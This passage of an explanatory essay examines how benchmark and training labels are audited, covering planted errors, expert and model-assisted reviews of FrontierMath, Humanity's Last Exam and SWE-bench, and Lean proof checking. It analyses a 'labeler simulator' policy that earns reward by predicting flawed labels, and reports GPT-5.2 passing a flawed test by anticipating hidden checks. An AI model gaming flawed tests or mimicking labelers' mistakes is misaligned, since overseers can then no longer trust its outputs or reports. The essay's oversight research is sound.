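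Planting errors is an improvement, but it replaces the assumption that the checkers are independent with the assumption that planted errors resemble natural ones. Planted errors can be harder or easier to find than natural ones. The contractors who inserted bugs for OpenAI's code critic kept those that a critic sometimes missed, which probably made them harder to find than ordinary bugs. Someone who plants errors carelessly might instead insert ones that stand out.

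The bigger difficulty is that people can plant only errors they can think of. In the vault story, staged tampering can't test for tricks that humans can't understand. If nobody knows how to plant errors like the 80 invisible ones in the first example, the corrected estimate of 167 leaves them out too.

A bad result on planted errors is therefore easier to interpret than a good one. If checkers miss half of them, they almost certainly miss some natural errors of the same kind, but finding them all shows only that the checkers can find the kinds of error someone thought to plant.

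## What stronger models find in labels people had already checked

Developers can recheck the same labels when better models become available, to look for errors that nobody thought to plant. Benchmarks suit this because experts wrote and reviewed many of the answers before today's strongest models existed.

### Benchmarks that experts had already reviewed

FrontierMath contains several hundred unpublished math problems that can take a specialist hours or days to solve. Epoch AI, the research group that developed it, estimated at release that 7% of the problems had errors. After 127 runs of various models, the group knew of uncorrected errors in only 2%, according to its *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025). In May 2026, its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. People then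 checked the flags, and in June *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* put the share of problems with errors at 42%. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338.

Better models probably explain only part of this increase. Epoch had previously recorded errors as it came across them, whereas the 2026 review covered the whole collection. The final figure may also include errors too minor to count as fatal.

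Earlier models must often have disagreed with the flawed answers too, but their disagreement was weak evidence of a label error because they were often wrong themselves. Suppose 10% of the answers in a benchmark's key are wrong, and a model never makes the same mistake as the key. A model that is right on 30% of the questions disagrees with the key on 73% of them, and the key is wrong in only 14% of those disagreements. A model that is right on 90% disagrees with the key on 19%, and the key is wrong in 53% of those disagreements.

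In October 2025, the best model matched FrontierMath's answers on only 29% of the problems in a single run, so it was hard to tell an error in the answer key from a problem that was too hard for the model. Epoch allowed for errors in 10% of the problems and concluded that another 20% were probably too hard for the models of the time. Since 42% had errors, some of that 20% probably went unsolved because the problem or its answer was wrong.

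The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that experts spent only a few minutes reviewing each question in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions from many subjects. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI tools for research, combined human review with AI analysis and found that about 29% of the chemistry and biology answers were wrong or misleading. The exam's developers later estimated the rate at 18% in their own check.

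In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the whole exam. Outside experts judged each question and answer, several leading models attempted each question eight times, and other experts weighed the judgments and the attempts. They accepted 668 questions unchanged and revised 1,143. The remaining 689 stayed uncertain, for example because experts disagreed or nobody involved knew enough about the subject. After the revisions, the average accuracy of eight models rose by 30 to 40 percentage points on the questions whose wording or answer had been wrong. Some of that gain is automatic, because the models' own attempts had helped the experts decide what to revise.

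The physics questions show how much a score can rise automatically when questions the model failed are removed. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists review questions that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had been marked wrong on in every attempt. The researchers cut the physics part of the exam from 202 questions to 116, and the model's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. But if the model had originally failed all 86 dropped questions, removing them would by itself have raised its score to 82%. The higher score therefore adds no evidence that the questions were flawed beyond the physicists' judgment, which is fairly strong evidence because they worked in the subfields they were checking.

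SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real problems in open-source software. Software tests accept or reject the model's code, so they act as the labeler. OpenAI built the benchmark in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 problems and keeping 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review of the 138 problems that its o3 model had not reliably solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and another team rechecked any flaw they reported. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 (about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark). In one, the tests rejected any solution that didn't use the function name "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentioned.

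OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 tasks. Agents that could run the code examined each flagged task several times, and a researcher made the final decision. This process classified 200 tasks as broken, while a separate review by five engineers per task classified 249. Both reviews covered only flagged tasks, so both counts could be too low.

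| Benchmark | What selected the suspect items | Who confirmed the flaws | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | AI-assisted review | Human reviewers | Errors in 42% of 350 problems |
| Humanity's Last Exam, all subjects | Experts and models' attempts | Further experts | 46% of 2,500 revised, 28% uncertain |
| Humanity's Last Exam, physics | GPT-5.6 Sol's failures | Physicists | 86 of 202 dropped |
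| SWE-bench Verified | o3's failures | At least six engineers per problem | Flaws in 59.4% of 138 problems |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Automatic filter | Five engineers per task | 34.1% of 731 broken |

These benchmarks don't seem unusually bad. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) ran an automated auditor on 168 benchmarks and found critical problems in more than a quarter of the tasks.

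Many of these flaws, however, are grading problems rather than wrong answers. In one physics problem, the solver has to find the tension in a rope that holds three balls together under a fourth. GPT-5.6 Sol answered P/(3√6), which equals the key's √6P/18, but the grading program gave it no credit. On CritPt, a set of advanced physics questions, the model's published score was 32.3%. Ansari and colleagues' physicists worked out their own answers to 56 of the 70 questions, and the model scored 82.6% on those with the original wording. Most of the difference therefore came from the evaluation. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* similarly found that about 30 of 100 inspected questions were invalid. Only about one of those had a wrong answer in the key, and nearly all the others had grading problems.

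### Flawed questions that models pass

An audit that starts from a model's failures can't find shared errors, because the model gets credit for them.

Ansari and colleagues' results for another benchmark suggest how much such an audit can miss. CMT-Benchmark has 50 questions on condensed matter theory, the physics of solids and liquids. The physicists repaired 29 and excluded one, so they considered 30 flawed. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol matched the original answer to 36 of the 50 at least once in four attempts. At least 16 of those 36 must be flawed, so an audit limited to questions the model always failed would have skipped more than half of the flawed questions. Some repairs only spelled out a missing convention, though, so the model may have reached the right answer by guessing what the question's author meant.

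Guessing what the author had in mind is close to simulating the labeler, and SWE-bench Verified has a clearer example. OpenAI found that a later model, GPT-5.2, had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one task, involving the website framework Django, required a setting called "edit_only" that the task description didn't clearly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had introduced this setting at about the time of the task, and it added the setting because hidden tests would check the new behavior.

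A model without that knowledge would probably have failed the task, and its failure could have led reviewers to the flawed tests. GPT-5.2 passed because it could predict what the tests required, so an audit based on its failures would have missed the flaw. OpenAI treats this as contamination, meaning the model had seen the benchmark's material in training. The result doesn't show that GPT-5.2 generally predicts labelers. But developers also use software tests to assign rewards in training, where a model that could predict a flawed test would earn more reward than one that did only what the task description specified.

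The scores on SWE-Bench Pro suggest that this isn't limited to a few tasks. Leading models passed 80.3% of the tasks, but the engineers had cleared only 65.9% of serious flaws or hadn't needed to review them. The models therefore passed broken tasks that made up at least 14.4% of the benchmark. Lax tests could explain many of these passes, but the engineers chose them as the main problem in only 9.4% of the benchmark. The models must have passed at least another 5% that had a different main problem, such as requiring details that the instructions left out.

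### A test that reviewers lacked

In each of these audits, people had the final word. A formal proof checker can settle some questions that people have misjudged for decades.

Finite simple groups are building blocks of symmetry, somewhat as prime numbers are building blocks of whole numbers. The original proof of their classification, which lists them all, takes up about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents that rewrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. The work took 24 days and produced 43.1 million lines of code.

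Most of the errors it found in the published articles were minor, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and missing conditions. Axiom also counted 34 noteworthy departures from the published record. The largest concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which helps to show that no group is missing from the list of finite simple groups. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) explains that Axiom found counterexamples to a claim that the theorem's 1986 proof depends on. The theorem is still true, and *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) proves it another way.

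The mathematicians were right that the theorem was true, but if we treat "this proof is valid" as the label, it had been wrong for forty years. A reviewer who reads a proof can accept a false step because it looks plausible or because a respected author wrote it, but Lean accepts a step only if it follows from what came before. Even if the model that wrote the Lean code had made the reviewers' mistake, it would have been unable to prove the false assertion.

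Lean doesn't check whether the formal statement expresses what people meant, though. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a short example. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. Stating this in Lean for all natural numbers makes it false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. An expert would quickly see the mistake in such a short statement, but the meaning of the classification's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups on the list.

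The proof is good evidence that those definitions are right. If a mistake had left one of the 26 groups off the list, the statement would be false and could not be proved. A definition loose enough to admit groups that don't belong would be harder to notice, because the weaker statement would still be provable.

People also have to compare the formal statement with the claim it is supposed to support. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by AI, 290 of them with Lean code. Xena reports that in about 38 of the 290, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not said that the code did, but someone who read only "checked in Lean" could have labeled all 290 main results as proved.

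### What the checking costs

Models have made suspect labels cheap to find. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), five models together audited 50 complex tasks for less than $15, or under 30 cents a task. The paper's tool, BenchGuard, found 12 defects in one benchmark that the benchmark's authors later confirmed. On another, it exactly matched 83.3% of the corrections that experts had made independently. Experts still need to review its findings, and its confidence ratings are not reliable enough to show which findings could skip that review.

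Expert review takes the most work. OpenAI's second look at SWE-bench Verified took at least 828 reviews by engineers, and its audit of SWE-Bench Pro took 1,430. Reviewing research mathematics is even slower. Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences describes a meeting in June 2026 at which 30 mathematicians spent two days judging AI answers to ten research problems. That is six days of expert work per problem, although each problem could have answers from several models. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* notes that reviewing a typical proof takes half a year or more, and that even at this meeting some answers fell on the border between a fixable flaw and a failure.

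A proof checker replaces much of this work with computation. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a benchmark of 68 problems that were still open in August 2026. Models have to prove or disprove them within a fixed budget, and Lean checks their proofs, so nobody needs to know the answers in advance. A mathematician still had to choose the problems, and someone had to write each one correctly in Lean. Checking can also take a lot of computation. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to examine its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend a machine with 96 processor cores.

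Leading models seem to share more of their mistakes as they improve, so a second model may confirm flags that the first model got wrong. Developers may be tempted to rely on a second model if the first produces flags faster than experts can check them.

### Three kinds of scale

"Scale" can mean stronger models, more data or tasks that people can't check, and each affects the 1,000-label example differently.

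| Change | Honest reporter matches | Labeler simulator matches | Simulator's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 930 | 970 | 40 |
| A stronger model detects 20 of the 30 shared errors | 910 | 970 | 60 |
| More data makes 10 of the 30 slips predictable | 930 | 980 | 50 |
| On harder tasks, labelers make 50 more errors that the model can detect and predict | 880 | 970 | 90 |

The stronger model now correctly answers 20 questions that it and the labelers used to get wrong. It can still predict the labels on those questions, because it can work out what a less capable reader would conclude. The honest reporter contradicts 20 more labels than before, while the simulator matches as many as it did. If the model could no longer predict those 20 labels, both policies would miss them and the simulator's lead would stay at 40. But a stronger model is unlikely to become unable to predict a mistake just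 because it has stopped making it.

Greater capability therefore improves the audit but also raises the reward for simulation. The model can detect 90 errors instead of 70, but 60 errors favor the simulator instead of 40. Developers who train on the uncorrected labels are worse off than with the weaker model. To be better off, they must first correct more than 20 of those 60 errors. Whether they can do so depends partly on whether the model can explain the errors to reviewers, and early evidence was mixed on whether explanations keep up with detection as models grow.

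The benchmark audits mostly concern stronger models, although they also involved more human effort than the original reviews. They support the first half of the argument, that better models help people find errors earlier reviewers missed. The best evidence here for the second half is GPT-5.2's success on SWE-bench tasks with flawed tests, but that success may come more from memory than from reasoning about the labeler.

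More data can reveal patterns in errors that looked random. Suppose 10 of the 30 slips came from labelers at the end of long shifts, when they tended to click the first option. Nobody would notice this in a small dataset, but with enough labels and a record of when each was made, a model could learn to predict these mistakes. Even without new patterns, the simulator's lead grows in proportion to the number of labels. The audits can't test the effect of more data, because the researchers kept the labels fixed. The tobacco archive is more relevant, since models trained on its hundreds of thousands of pages learned many of the library's filing mistakes.

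Labels on harder tasks contain more mistakes, and those mistakes are harder to confirm. The audits provide little evidence about these tasks because the reviewers had to set many of them aside. Zhai and colleagues left 689 questions unresolved, and Ansari and colleagues didn't audit 14 of CritPt's 70 questions, partly for lack of expertise. Their error rates cover only the questions experts could judge, and the rate among the others could be much higher. Axiom's work made it possible to reliably check a proof so long that few people could read it in full, but only because mathematicians could state precisely what it was supposed to prove. Nobody has a comparable formal statement of what it means for a plan to be safe or for a diamond to still be in its vault.
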